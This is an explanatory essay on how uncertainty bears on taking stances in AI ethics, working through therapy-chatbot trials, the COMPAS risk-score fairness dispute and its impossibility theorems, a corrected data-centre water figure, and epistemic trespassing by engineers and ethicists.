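# Uncertainty before taking a stance on AI ethics questions

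## What does it mean to be uncertain about an AI ethics question?

AI ethics is the part of applied ethics about how people should build, use and treat artificial intelligence. Applied ethics is the study of particular practices, such as punishment, abortion or the rationing of hospital beds, rather than of what makes anything right or wrong in general. A typical question in AI ethics is whether a clinic may offer patients a chatbot instead of a waiting list for therapy.

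Some writers hold that nobody should confidently answer an AI ethics question before studying the domain in depth. How good this advice is depends partly on what a person is uncertain about and what taking a stance would involve. A stance here means a firm position that a person treats as settled and usually states in public.

### Facts, values and words

Part of the clinic's question is factual. "The chatbot relieves depression" is an empirical premise, a claim about the world that observation could support or refute. Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in London in *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*. They gave Wysa, a self-help app with a conversational agent, to patients waiting for talking therapy on the National Health Service, and compared them with patients who waited without it. They calculated that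 they needed 393 patients to detect a two-point difference on a standard depression questionnaire, which they counted as clinically meaningful, and aimed for 480 to allow for dropouts. They randomised 76 patients, of whom 46 finished.

Depression scores fell by about 2.6 points in both groups over twelve weeks. After adjustment for starting scores, the groups differed by 0.28 points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to 3.4). That interval includes both a meaningful benefit and an equally meaningful harm, so someone who was unsure about the app before the trial should be nearly as unsure after it.

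Other studies had mixed results. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, summarised a trial in which users of a generative chatbot improved more than people on a waiting list. That chatbot composes its own replies, whereas the Wysa app drew on a fixed library of content. Two months later Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, reported a null result for women around the time of childbirth. Mutale, Karanika-Murray and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of the use of automated chatbots within one psychological therapy and counselling service*, concluded that chatbots can help to keep patients engaged while they wait. But symptoms improved in every group they compared, so the improvement alone is not evidence that the chatbot helped.

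Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) collected 119 articles for *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. The conceptual papers among them covered 22 types of risk, from emotional dependence to the reinforcement of delusions. Diel and colleagues say it is unclear how often these harms occur and how badly they affect users.

Even if all these trials were finished and large enough, the clinic's manager might still not know what to do, because her verdict also needs normative premises, which are claims about what is good, right, fair or owed. She might not know, for example, whether a clinic owes every patient the attention of a human being, or whether modest help for everyone in the queue is better than good help for the few whom the therapists can reach. Moral uncertainty is not knowing which normative premises are true, even when the facts are known. The Stanford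 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* likewise distinguishes doubt about fundamental moral principles from doubt about morally relevant facts. Ordinary people seem to make this distinction too. In a doctoral dissertation at Heidelberg, Theisen found that people's uncertainty about hard moral cases has two psychological dimensions, which closely match the empirical and the normative.

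A third source of doubt is unclear concepts. People can agree on the facts and the values and still differ because a key word has no fixed meaning. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, a 2025 statute that forbids AI systems to provide therapy on their own, for example, defines therapy as any service meant to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health. It excludes religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that are open to the public and do not purport to offer therapy. Meinert and colleagues describe Wysa as a self-help tool, but it contains therapeutic exercises. It is hard to tell from the definition whether such an app counts as therapy, and more trial data would not help.

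The phrase "in place of a waiting list" is just as ambiguous. It can mean using an app while waiting for a therapist or using one instead of a therapist. The London patients kept their place in the queue and had nearly six therapy sessions on average during the trial, with or without the app, so the results apply only to the first meaning.

The word "may" has both a legal and a moral sense. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. A ban settles what a clinic in one of those states may lawfully do, but not the moral question of whether legislators were right to pass it.

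### Four things people call taking a stance

The manager could respond to all this in several ways, and everyday talk of "taking a stance" blurs them together.

She could have a **credence**, which is how likely she thinks a claim is, as a number from 0 to 1. She might give 0.6 to the claim that the clinic may offer the chatbot. Few people mind such numbers for elections, but many find them odd for moral claims, and Sepielli takes this objection seriously in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*. If a basic moral principle is true, it is arguably true of necessity, so it is hard to see how its probability could be 0.35 rather than 1 or 0. The easiest reply is that people do have middling degrees of confidence in moral claims, and can be more confident of one than of another. They don't have to name a precise figure, since a range will do. This psychological reply is enough for describing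 what somebody thinks, but Sepielli finds it incomplete because a theory of how to act should rest on more than what is in the agent's own head.

She could **suspend judgment**. Friedman (2013) argues in *Suspended Judgment* that this takes more than having no opinion. In one example, two readers consider whether Friedman's mother sat on the jury in a bank robbery trial in late 1970. One sees that he has no evidence and settles on not knowing. The other starts to think about it but is interrupted and drops the matter. Neither believes anything about the jury, but only the first has suspended judgment. Friedman treats suspension as a distinct attitude of settled indecision, which a person can have while leaning one way. The rival account in *Suspending is believing* is that suspension is a belief, roughly that one cannot yet tell.

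Some philosophers identify suspending judgment with having any precise credence between 0 and 1, rather than treating it as a separate attitude. Friedman objects that there are cases in which a person must give a claim zero credence but may still suspend judgment about it. Del Rio replies in *Absence of Evidence Against Belief as Credence 1* that this argument relies on two different notions of rationality. The dispute is unresolved, but the proposed definition fits ordinary speech poorly, because a manager with a credence of 0.97 would be suspending judgment just as much as one with a credence of 0.5. It is more informative to state one's credence and whether one regards the question as still open.

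She could **assert** a view in public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines asserting as claiming that something is the case. People can do that without believing it, or believe it and keep quiet. Asserting may also have different standards from believing or acting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* treats the proposal that one needs knowledge to assert as separate from the proposals that one needs it to believe or to act.

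Philosophers defend views in print that most of their colleagues reject. Barnett argues in *Philosophy Without Belief* that if disagreement makes it irrational to believe such views, then philosophers who believe them are irrational and those who don't are insincere. Barnett proposes that philosophers form their views by reasoning that sets worries about disagreement aside, so that they can hold a view sincerely without fully believing it. Fleisher's *Defense of Endorsement* describes a related attitude, in which inquirers stay committed to their favoured views and advocate for them while inquiry continues. Both proposals suit a seminar, where everyone knows that speakers may defend views they don't fully believe. But a patient who hears a doctor say flatly that chatbots are fine has no reason to suspect that the doctor is only defending a hypothesis.

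Finally, she could **act**, which has the weakest link with confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on moral decision-making retells a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, can give her patient drug A, which will relieve a skin complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C is a complete cure and the other is fatal, but she cannot tell which is which. If a cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, then B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while A has 90. Jill should prescribe A without hesitation, although she is certain that one of the other drugs would be better.

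Sepielli gives an example with longer odds, a 1-in-1,000 chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity in twenty years. A one-million-dollar device would deflect it if work starts now. People should build it, even though there is a 99.9% chance of wasting the money. If one simply multiplies value by probability, the device is worth its price as long as humanity's survival is worth more than a billion dollars.

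The same pattern may hold when the doubt is moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone with 49% credence that the members of some animal species matter morally, who could do a human being a tiny favour by massively harming those animals. Doing so looks reckless, even though she thinks the animals probably don't matter. Philosophers disagree about which rule should govern such choices, and some deny that a person's moral doubts affect what she ought to do at all.

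The clinic's manager cannot avoid acting, because patients either receive the link to the chatbot or they do not. If her credence that it helps is 0.4, she might firmly decide to offer it because it is cheap and she can withdraw it later, or just as firmly refuse because she thinks the rare harms are too grave. Neither decision requires her to raise her credence or tell anyone that the matter is settled.

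### The argument for waiting

Ethics Unwrapped, an educational programme at the University of Texas, makes a plain case for withholding judgement. The first of its posts, Ethics Unwrapped (2025), starts from the textbook rule that sound ethical decisions begin with establishing the facts, then describes how much the experts disagree. Of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on AI, Yann LeCun dismissed the prophecies of doom, while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The post questions whether anyone who knows so little can confidently judge the people who build AI or those who want to stop them.

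Ethics Unwrapped (2026) looked again a year later and found little progress. It cites eight experts who disagreed about AI's effects on jobs and medicine when the *New York Times* asked them for five-year forecasts. The post overstates the disagreement on jobs, since one expert said AI would significantly raise American unemployment, one said it would not, and six gave no opinion. It also notes that chatbots seem to worsen some people's mental health and comfort others, and that it is hard to tell which effect is greater. For now, it says, moral certainty about AI is "thwarted by rampant factual uncertainty".

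This overlooks a distinction. Although Jill does not know which drug cures and which kills, she can still be certain that she ought to prescribe the safe one. Someone who lacks facts can't be certain which option would turn out best, but she may still be certain what to do given her evidence. The posts also attribute the uncertainty only to missing facts, even though a manager who had every fact could still be unsure what she owes her patients.

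A fuller version draws on more than missing facts:

1. A verdict on a particular use of AI rests on many premises, some empirical, some normative, and some about what the key words mean.
2. Those premises belong to specialised fields, such as psychiatry, statistics, law and moral philosophy, and hardly anyone is competent in all of them.
3. People who are well informed about the question disagree about the answer.
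4. First judgments are unstable: the same person may judge the same case differently on another day, or when someone words it differently.
5. So a person's confidence should wait until she has studied the domain, and until then she should hold her view as uncertain and report it that way.

The first four steps are mostly claims that evidence can support or undermine, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true. The fifth adds a norm that confidence should not exceed the grounds for it, which applies to both credence and assertion. A reader could accept the norm for credence but hold, with Barnett or Fleisher, that inquirers may advocate views they do not fully believe. Someone can also accept all five steps and still act while uncertain.

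The third step is in tension with the last. If well-informed people still disagree, study has not brought them to a shared answer, and a newcomer who studies the question may not be entitled to much confidence either. Read strictly, the argument could imply that people should wait indefinitely before taking a stance. A milder reading is only that they should study the question before becoming confident, though study may not lead to confidence.

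### Uncertainty without relativism

The argument for holding back does not depend on relativism, though it can sound that way. Relativism is the view that what is right depends on the standards of a person or a culture, so two people with opposite verdicts may both be correct. The clinic's question may have a correct answer that nobody can know yet, just as an asteroid either is or is not on course for Earth, whatever odds astronomers give. Sepielli remarks that it is hard to make sense of moral inquiry without supposing that people are uncertain about moral claims.

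High confidence does not make a view right. Sepielli writes that it would be absurd to excuse a Nazi's crimes because he was very sure of his principles. How well grounded his confidence was seems to matter more. A relativist can also accept the five steps, since she may be unsure what her culture's standards imply about a new technology.

The argument also does not imply that moral questions have no answers. If they had none, the manager would have nothing to find out about what she owes her patients, and the advice to study first would lose much of its point. The argument is also compatible with near-certainty about other moral questions. Nobody needs to study before saying that it is wrong to torture someone for amusement, because that judgment does not depend on a long chain of contested premises.

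## Why does one verdict rest on so many uncertain premises?

The claim that courts should not use algorithmic risk scores does depend on a long chain of contested premises. A risk score is an estimate of how likely a defendant is to be arrested again or to miss a court date. Some American judges see such scores when they decide on bail, sentences or parole. One argument against the practice goes like this:

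1. The scores predict poorly.
2. Judges who decide without them do at least as well.
3. Judges who see the scores let them affect their decisions.
4. The scores are unfair to some groups of defendants.
5. The people who choose and design the scores have no right to make the necessary trade-offs for everyone else.

The list mixes statistics, psychology, law and moral philosophy. So this is what the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls a hybridized question, one that takes evidence or skills from two or more fields to answer.

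### The evidence on each premise

Accuracy is the easiest to measure. COMPAS, a tool that the company Northpointe sold to American courts, scores defendants from 1 to 10. The American newsroom ProPublica tested it on defendants in Broward County, Florida, in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016). Given two random defendants, COMPAS ranked their risk correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Northpointe reported 68% in its own study and cited a rule of thumb that 70% is satisfactory. Even so, people with high scores were 3.5 times as likely to reoffend as people with low ones. Whether the tool's accuracy is poor depends on what it is compared with.

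The data also record new arrests rather than new crimes, as Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. According to FBI statistics, police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some people with no new arrest probably did reoffend.

*Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a US city where judges saw an algorithm's risk score and release recommendation for each defendant between 2016 and 2020, and could overrule the recommendation. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of these judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. They found that the other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. This counts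 against the premise that judges do at least as well without an algorithm, but only indirectly, since all of them could see the score before they overruled it. Individual judges are also hard to test. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) notes that researchers can run an algorithm on a huge set of cases but cannot know what one judge would decide in all of them.

It is less clear how much the scores change what judges do. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which a pretrial tool's recommendations did not make a judge's cash bail decisions more accurate. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2025) describes research which found that judges in Virginia relied on a sentencing tool at first, but less over time.

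Presentation and politics also seem to affect how judges use algorithmic advice. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that adding a recommendation changed judges' bail decisions even when the underlying predictions stayed the same. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and went back to normal soon afterwards. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. If so, both their harms and their benefits have probably been smaller than critics and supporters expect.

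Evidence helps least with the question of who may decide. Somebody has to choose what a tool predicts and how high a score must be to count as high risk. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as wrongly flagging someone who would not reoffend. A designer who picks a cutoff is implicitly picking such a ratio. In Pennsylvania and Virginia, elected legislators have at least passed statutes allowing the use of risk tools in sentencing. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that how strongly to correct for group differences is a question of values, which people have to contest politically rather than leave to technical experts.

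### Multiplying the premises

Suppose someone gives each of the five premises a credence of 0.8. If the premises are independent, so that learning whether some are true wouldn't change her credence in the others, her credence that all five are true should be 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. Although she finds each premise likely, her credence that at least one is false should be about 0.67.

Learning more about a single premise may not help much. Becoming certain that the scores predict poorly would raise the product only from 0.33 to 0.41, although this argument would fail if she became certain that they predict well. Changing one input at a time to see which ones change the conclusion is called sensitivity analysis.

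This arithmetic can mislead, however, because the premises may be correlated. For instance, if police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, arrest data misrepresent who reoffends. The scores would then be less accurate and less fair than they seem, so evidence for either premise is also evidence for the other. If the first premise has a probability of 0.8, and each later one has a probability of 0.95 given that those before it are true, then the probability that all five are true is 0.8 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.65, about twice the earlier figure.

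Correlation can also make premises less likely to be true together. Judges who notice that a tool predicts poorly may stop relying on it, which makes it less likely that the scores are both inaccurate and influential. If each of the five premises has a probability of 0.8 and nothing is known about how they are correlated, the probability that all five are true could be anything from 0 to 0.8.

Several separate arguments can also support the same conclusion. The figure of 0.33 is the reader's credence that all the premises of this argument are true, not her credence that courts should not use risk scores. Narayanan describes another objection that needs none of the premises about accuracy or group differences. Some legal theorists argue that detaining people for what they might do means no longer treating them as responsible agents. Narayanan considers this debate worth having but does not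 take a side. Suppose our reader gives this objection a 0.4 chance of being sound and sufficient, independently of the first argument. Her credence that at least one of the two arguments works is then 1 − (0.67 × 0.6) ≈ 0.60, so she should now think the conclusion more likely true than false.

Even this is too simple, because few moral arguments are sufficient on their own. Detaining people on the basis of predictions might wrong them and still be justified if it protects enough potential victims. Arguments for the opposite verdict also depend on many premises. "Courts should use risk scores" requires, among other things, that the scores add to what judges already know and that judges use them well. So even if the premises for one verdict are unlikely to all be true, that is no reason to adopt the other.

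The result also depends on how finely one divides the argument. Someone who assigns 0.8 to every premise out of habit can make any view look improbable by adding steps, since ten such premises multiply to about 0.11. Splitting a premise in two shouldn't change the result, because two independent halves of a 0.8 premise need about 0.89 each. Multiplying is most useful as a check on people who find each step of an argument plausible and conclude that the whole argument must be plausible too.

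### The COMPAS dispute

The premise about fairness has caused the most argument. In May 2016, ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), which reported that COMPAS was biased against Black people. ProPublica had obtained the scores of everyone Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014, and matched pretrial defendants' scores to criminal records to see who was charged with a new crime within two years. It counted a score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

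| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend but whom the tool labelled higher risk. For Black defendants it was 805 out of 1,795, nearly twice the rate for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders labelled low risk, was higher for white defendants. So COMPAS tended to overestimate the risk of Black defendants and underestimate that of white defendants. Differences in criminal history did not fully explain the gap. After adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and severity of the charge,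 Chouldechova found that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants still had 1.72 times the odds of a higher-risk label.

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. The company looked at positive predictive value, the share of people with a higher-risk label who did reoffend. This was similar for Black and white defendants, at 63% and 59%, so the label meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp made a related defence in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They found that COMPAS was well calibrated by race, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate, and concluded that ProPublica's statistics were faulty and did not show racial bias.

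ProPublica had made a different mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that an error with a cutoff date had left too many reoffenders in the two-year data. The correct overall reoffending rate was 36.2%, not 45.1%. The correction changes the positive predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

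### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica and Northpointe were not really disagreeing about the numbers, since anyone can calculate both sides' figures from the same table. Chouldechova showed that the two standards of fairness conflict whenever the groups reoffend at different rates. The proof needs only four quantities for each group:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
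- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool does not flag.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags pN × (1−FNR) of them. It wrongly flags (1−p)N × FPR of the others. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of wrong flags to correct flags is (1−PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and rearranging gives

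FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR).

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 300 of them. Since 60% of its flags are correct, it must flag 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, which is a false positive rate of 0.40. In the second group the base rate is 0.25. The tool flags 150 of the 250 reoffenders and 100 of the 750 others, which is a false positive rate of 0.13. A flag is equally reliable in both groups and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders, but someone who will not reoffend is three times as likely to be flagged in the first group.

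A designer can remove this difference only by creating another. If the tool flagged 100 of the first group's 500 reoffenders instead of 300, that group's false positive rate would fall to the second group's 0.13, but the tool would miss 80% of reoffenders in the first group and 40% in the second. If the designer instead gave the first group the second group's error rates, a flag would be right 82% of the time in the first group and 60% of the time in the second. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat flagged people differently depending on their group.

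In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that can take any value from 0 to 1, without a cutoff. They considered three conditions. The score should be calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. The average score of reoffenders should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who do not reoffend.

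To prove this, let p be the share of a group that reoffends, x the average score of its non-reoffenders, and y the average score of its reoffenders. If the score is calibrated, ten people with a score of 0.3 include three reoffenders on average, so the average score across the group equals p. That average is also (1−p)x + py, so (1−p)x = p(1−y). The last two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means that the score predicts perfectly. So a score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three only if one of these exceptions is close to true.

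### What the theorem leaves open

Better engineering can't remove the conflict unless it achieves perfect prediction. A court can't avoid it by replacing the software with judges either, because Kleinberg and colleagues make no assumptions about how the scores are produced. Unequal error rates alone also don't prove that a designer was careless or prejudiced, since any tool with equal predictive values will have them when base rates differ.

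It does not show which standard courts should prefer, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one. Each has something in its favor. A judge needs to know how likely a person with a given label is to reoffend, and equal predictive values ensure that the answer does not depend on race. A defendant who is not going to reoffend cares about her chance of getting the wrong label, and may reasonably object if it is twice as high for people of her race as for others.

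How much this matters depends on what courts do with the label. Chouldechova considers a simple rule that gives everyone with a high-risk label a longer sentence than everyone without one. Among people who would not reoffend, the group with more false positives then receives a larger average penalty. The gap equals the difference between the two sentences multiplied by the difference between the two false positive rates. If the label added a year, then by ProPublica's figures, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would get about two and a half extra months on average. But some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble. A false positive then means that someone receives support she did not need, and the group with more false negatives has the stronger complaint.

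The word "fair" hides this choice. Silk and MacDonald warn in their textbook, *An Inquirer's Guide to Ethics in AI*, that developers who all endorse fairness may mean incompatible things by it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes that practitioners have to choose explicitly between the trade-offs in each domain.

Ten years after ProPublica's article, the mathematics is settled and has become more general. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, proved that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair. If the data for two groups differ at all, a model can pass every test on the list and still fail another, even when base rates are equal. This result is less damaging than it sounds, because the failed test may measure a difference that nobody has any moral reason to care about, and the proof does not distinguish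 such differences from serious ones. Matsui Smola and Smola also show that approximate fairness is possible and calculate how much predictive power one has to give up for it.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai question the numbers that go into the theorem. They argue that COMPAS makes the racial bias in its data worse, and that making a tool fairer need not make it less accurate. Critics who say it does are measuring accuracy against rearrests, which partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest. If two groups commit crimes at the same rate but police arrest one of them more often, some of the difference in base rates comes from policing. The theorem would still apply to predictions of arrest, but not to predictions of crime, which are presumably what courts care about. Since nobody observes all crimes, it is hard to say how much of the difference is real.

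*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* suggests that the dispute over COMPAS might never have happened if judges and lawyers had known that its scores depended largely on age and criminal history. Unlike COMPAS, most risk tools in criminal justice are transparent, so complaints about secrecy do not apply to risk scores in general.

Narayanan goes further and asks what we would think of COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. It would still be unclear whether the state may lock people up because of predictions, and whether defendants could understand and challenge their scores. Narayanan, who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, thinks that unequal error rates are a warning sign that a system may be discriminatory, but that designers should not treat equal rates as a target. If he is right, someone could resolve the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe and still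 not know whether courts should use risk scores.

### A moral complaint with a wrong figure

A complaint can also go wrong at a much simpler step. In *Empire of AI*, a 2025 book about OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao describes how activists resisted a data centre that Google wanted to build in Cerrillos, near Santiago, Chile. She writes that the data centre could use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's population of about 88,000.

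Masley (2025), a blogger who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, noticed that this could not be right, because it implied that each resident used less than a fifth of a litre of water a day. An adult needs to drink at least two litres. Hao (2025) investigated and published a correction that December. A Chilean government document had reported the town's water use in litres, but the figures were in cubic metres, each of which is 1,000 litres. Google's application allowed for 169 litres a second, or about 5.33 billion litres a year. The residents used 5.10 billion litres in 2019, not 5.10 million, so the correct ratio is 1.045 instead of 1,045. The corrected sentence says that the data centre could use more water than the town's population.

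The corrected figure is still open to challenge, because 169 litres a second was the most that Google would have been allowed to draw. Masley argued that data centres normally use far less than their permits allow. A Google site in Oregon with a similar permit used about a fifth of it. From this he estimated that the Chilean data centre would have added 3% to the demand on a water system that serves 650,000 people. He wrongly converted 3.8 million litres a day into 1.77 billion litres a year instead of 1.39 billion, but the result still rounds to 3%. Hao kept the maximum because there is no agreed way to discount it and companies can later ask for more. Amazon, for example, asked to increase its permitted water use at three data centres in Spain by 48%.

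Hao also corrected a claim that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year worldwide by 2027. The study behind this number estimated withdrawal, which includes water that power plants take from a river and then return. Its estimate for consumption, meaning water that evaporates, was about a tenth as large.

Several parts of the complaint do not depend on either figure. WIRED (2025) points out that Chile was nearing its fifteenth straight year of drought, and that a single facility asking for more water than a town's residents use is still a serious matter. After a court ordered Google to reconsider how climate change would affect the local aquifer, the company paused the project and then dropped it. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell, told WIRED that data centres' water use is a big problem in places already short of water, though not a national crisis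 in the United States.

The normative premises are also unaffected. Hao describes Google's environmental approval as largely a rubber-stamp process, in which activists had to find the water figure in a 347-page filing. The objection that residents had too little say over their drinking water therefore mostly stands, but anyone who objected because they thought the data centre would use a thousand times as much water as the town should be much less confident than before.

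## Does knowing one field qualify someone to judge a question that spans several?

The blogger who found the error in Hao's water figure was not a hydrologist. He needed only arithmetic and a rough idea of how much water people drink. Deciding whether Google should have built the data centre would take much more, including some knowledge of aquifers, Chilean law and what a company owes its neighbours. An expert on any one of these may feel qualified to settle the whole question.

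Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, argues that experts in one field usually aren't qualified to judge a question that spans several, and he calls it epistemic trespassing when they judge it anyway. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against nuclear weapons. Pauling later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could cure the common cold and treat other diseases. When medical researchers ran studies and found no such benefits, he accused them of fraud and careless science.

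### What expertise requires

Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, which can be much narrower than a university subject. Experts in a field have enough evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Titles and fame don't make someone an expert in this sense, and experts can still be wrong. Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, although many of his views were mistaken.

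Some hybridized questions require evidence from several fields, some require skills from several, and some require both. Judging whether a therapy chatbot responds safely to suicidal users requires both, because it involves interpreting clinical records and understanding how the software produces its replies. Questions can become hybridized over time. Philosophers studied free will for decades through definitions and thought experiments before neuroscientists and psychologists produced evidence that seemed to bear on it.

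An expert who realises that she has answered a hybridized question with only her own field's resources has a reason to be less confident in her answer. She lacks relevant evidence or skills from another field, so she did not form her judgment in a reliable or responsible way. Philosophers call this reason higher-order evidence because it concerns how well she formed her view, and it doesn't show that her answer is false.

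Missing evidence does not always matter. Ballantyne imagines a mechanic who can test an engine for a fault in five minutes or in several hours. If the quick test is reliable, she can trust it without running the longer one. An expert in one field who judges a question that spans several is worse off, because knowing that the question draws on other fields gives her a reason to doubt that her own field's test is good enough. Ballantyne doesn't say how much this should lower her confidence.

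He does not object to people who only investigate another field, because they are not yet claiming to have the answer and investigating is how they would get the evidence they lack. They can also keep their confident claims narrow or conditional. A statistician who has never studied law can say that ProPublica's and Northpointe's standards of fairness conflict when base rates differ. She would be trespassing if she added that courts must therefore stop using risk scores.

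Ballantyne also sets aside beliefs that rest on widely shared experience or intuition. A software engineer does not trespass on moral philosophy by saying that cruelty is wrong. But people often disagree about whether a normative premise in an AI question is that obvious.

### Three defences

A trespasser can keep her confidence if she has good reason to think she has done nothing wrong. She might argue that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. Ballantyne accepts this defence against astrologers, who have skills he lacks but no reliable method. But people can easily think a field is worthless, and many philosophers have told Ballantyne that a famous problem in his own subfield was a waste of time. It is hard to show that a field is worthless without learning so much about it that one is no longer trespassing.

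She might instead say that her own field's evidence is conclusive. Then she has to explain why informed people are still arguing.

Ballantyne expects the most common defence to be that skills transfer from one field to another. But transfer often fails when the tasks look different, even if they have the same structure. In one experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve the same puzzle when it was about warfare. Skills did transfer in a classic experiment in which boys in Cincinnati shot BB guns at a target under water. One group had first learned how water bends light, and when the experimenters changed the depth of the target, that group needed fewer shots to hit it. However, the new task was almost identical to the old one.

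People can also use a skill where it doesn't apply. Researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain was. About three quarters gave a number.

Ballantyne concludes that trespassers should doubt this defence unless they have a record of good judgment in the other field or know that its problems have the same structure as those in their own. Even then, they would lack the other field's evidence.

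### Engineers judging fairness

American agencies that enforce employment law have a rule of thumb for spotting disparate impact, which is roughly unintentional discrimination. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of disparate impact. For example, if an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.7, which is below the threshold.

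In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) describe how computer scientists turned the four-fifths rule into a general measure of fairness, and call this epistemic trespassing. US agencies treat a low ratio between two groups' selection rates as evidence of disparate impact, but the computer scientists made it the definition. They also extended the rule from employment to any yes-or-no decision, and compared the minority with the majority instead of with the most successful group.

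Courts give more weight to whether a difference is statistically significant. They also consider which population is the right comparison, and an employer can defend a practice by showing a business need for it. The ratio can mislead in both directions. If a firm hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is only 0.6, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 65% of the time. A firm that hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women passes with a ratio of 0.84, although chance would almost never produce a gap that large. A lender that approves 98% of one group and 90% of another also passes, even though it rejects the second group five times as often.

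In February 2022, Watkins and colleagues examined seven software toolkits that test models for bias, and found that six suggested the 80% threshold. One of the six, Aequitas, also applied it to other measures, such as false positive rates, and according to its documentation any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 "will be deemed fair". A screening device for American employers was now being used to judge whether almost any model was fair. The seventh toolkit, Microsoft's Fairlearn, didn't suggest the threshold, but a data scientist who found none there took the 80% figure from another toolkit. People had downloaded the toolkits more than 600,000 times in total, though this doesn't show how many of them relied on the threshold.

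### Ethicists judging engineering

Ethicists can also get engineering wrong. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 70 ethics workshops for engineering teams at Google between 2019 and 2025. In one, the lead facilitator made a mistake about the architecture of the team's system. Team members exchanged glances and several visibly withdrew. A co-facilitator who knew the technology better admitted the error and explained how her colleague's ethical point still applied, and the team joined in again.

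Other sessions recovered less well. Some facilitators offered solutions based on a superficial reading of machine-learning concepts that engineers had moved on from years earlier.

This is evidence about how ethicists lose credibility, not about whether they are wrong. Lange and colleagues include current and former Google staff, the teams had volunteered, and nobody formally measured whether the workshops improved decisions. In the networked system case, the ethical point still held after the correction, much as some objections to the Chilean data centre still held after the new water figure.

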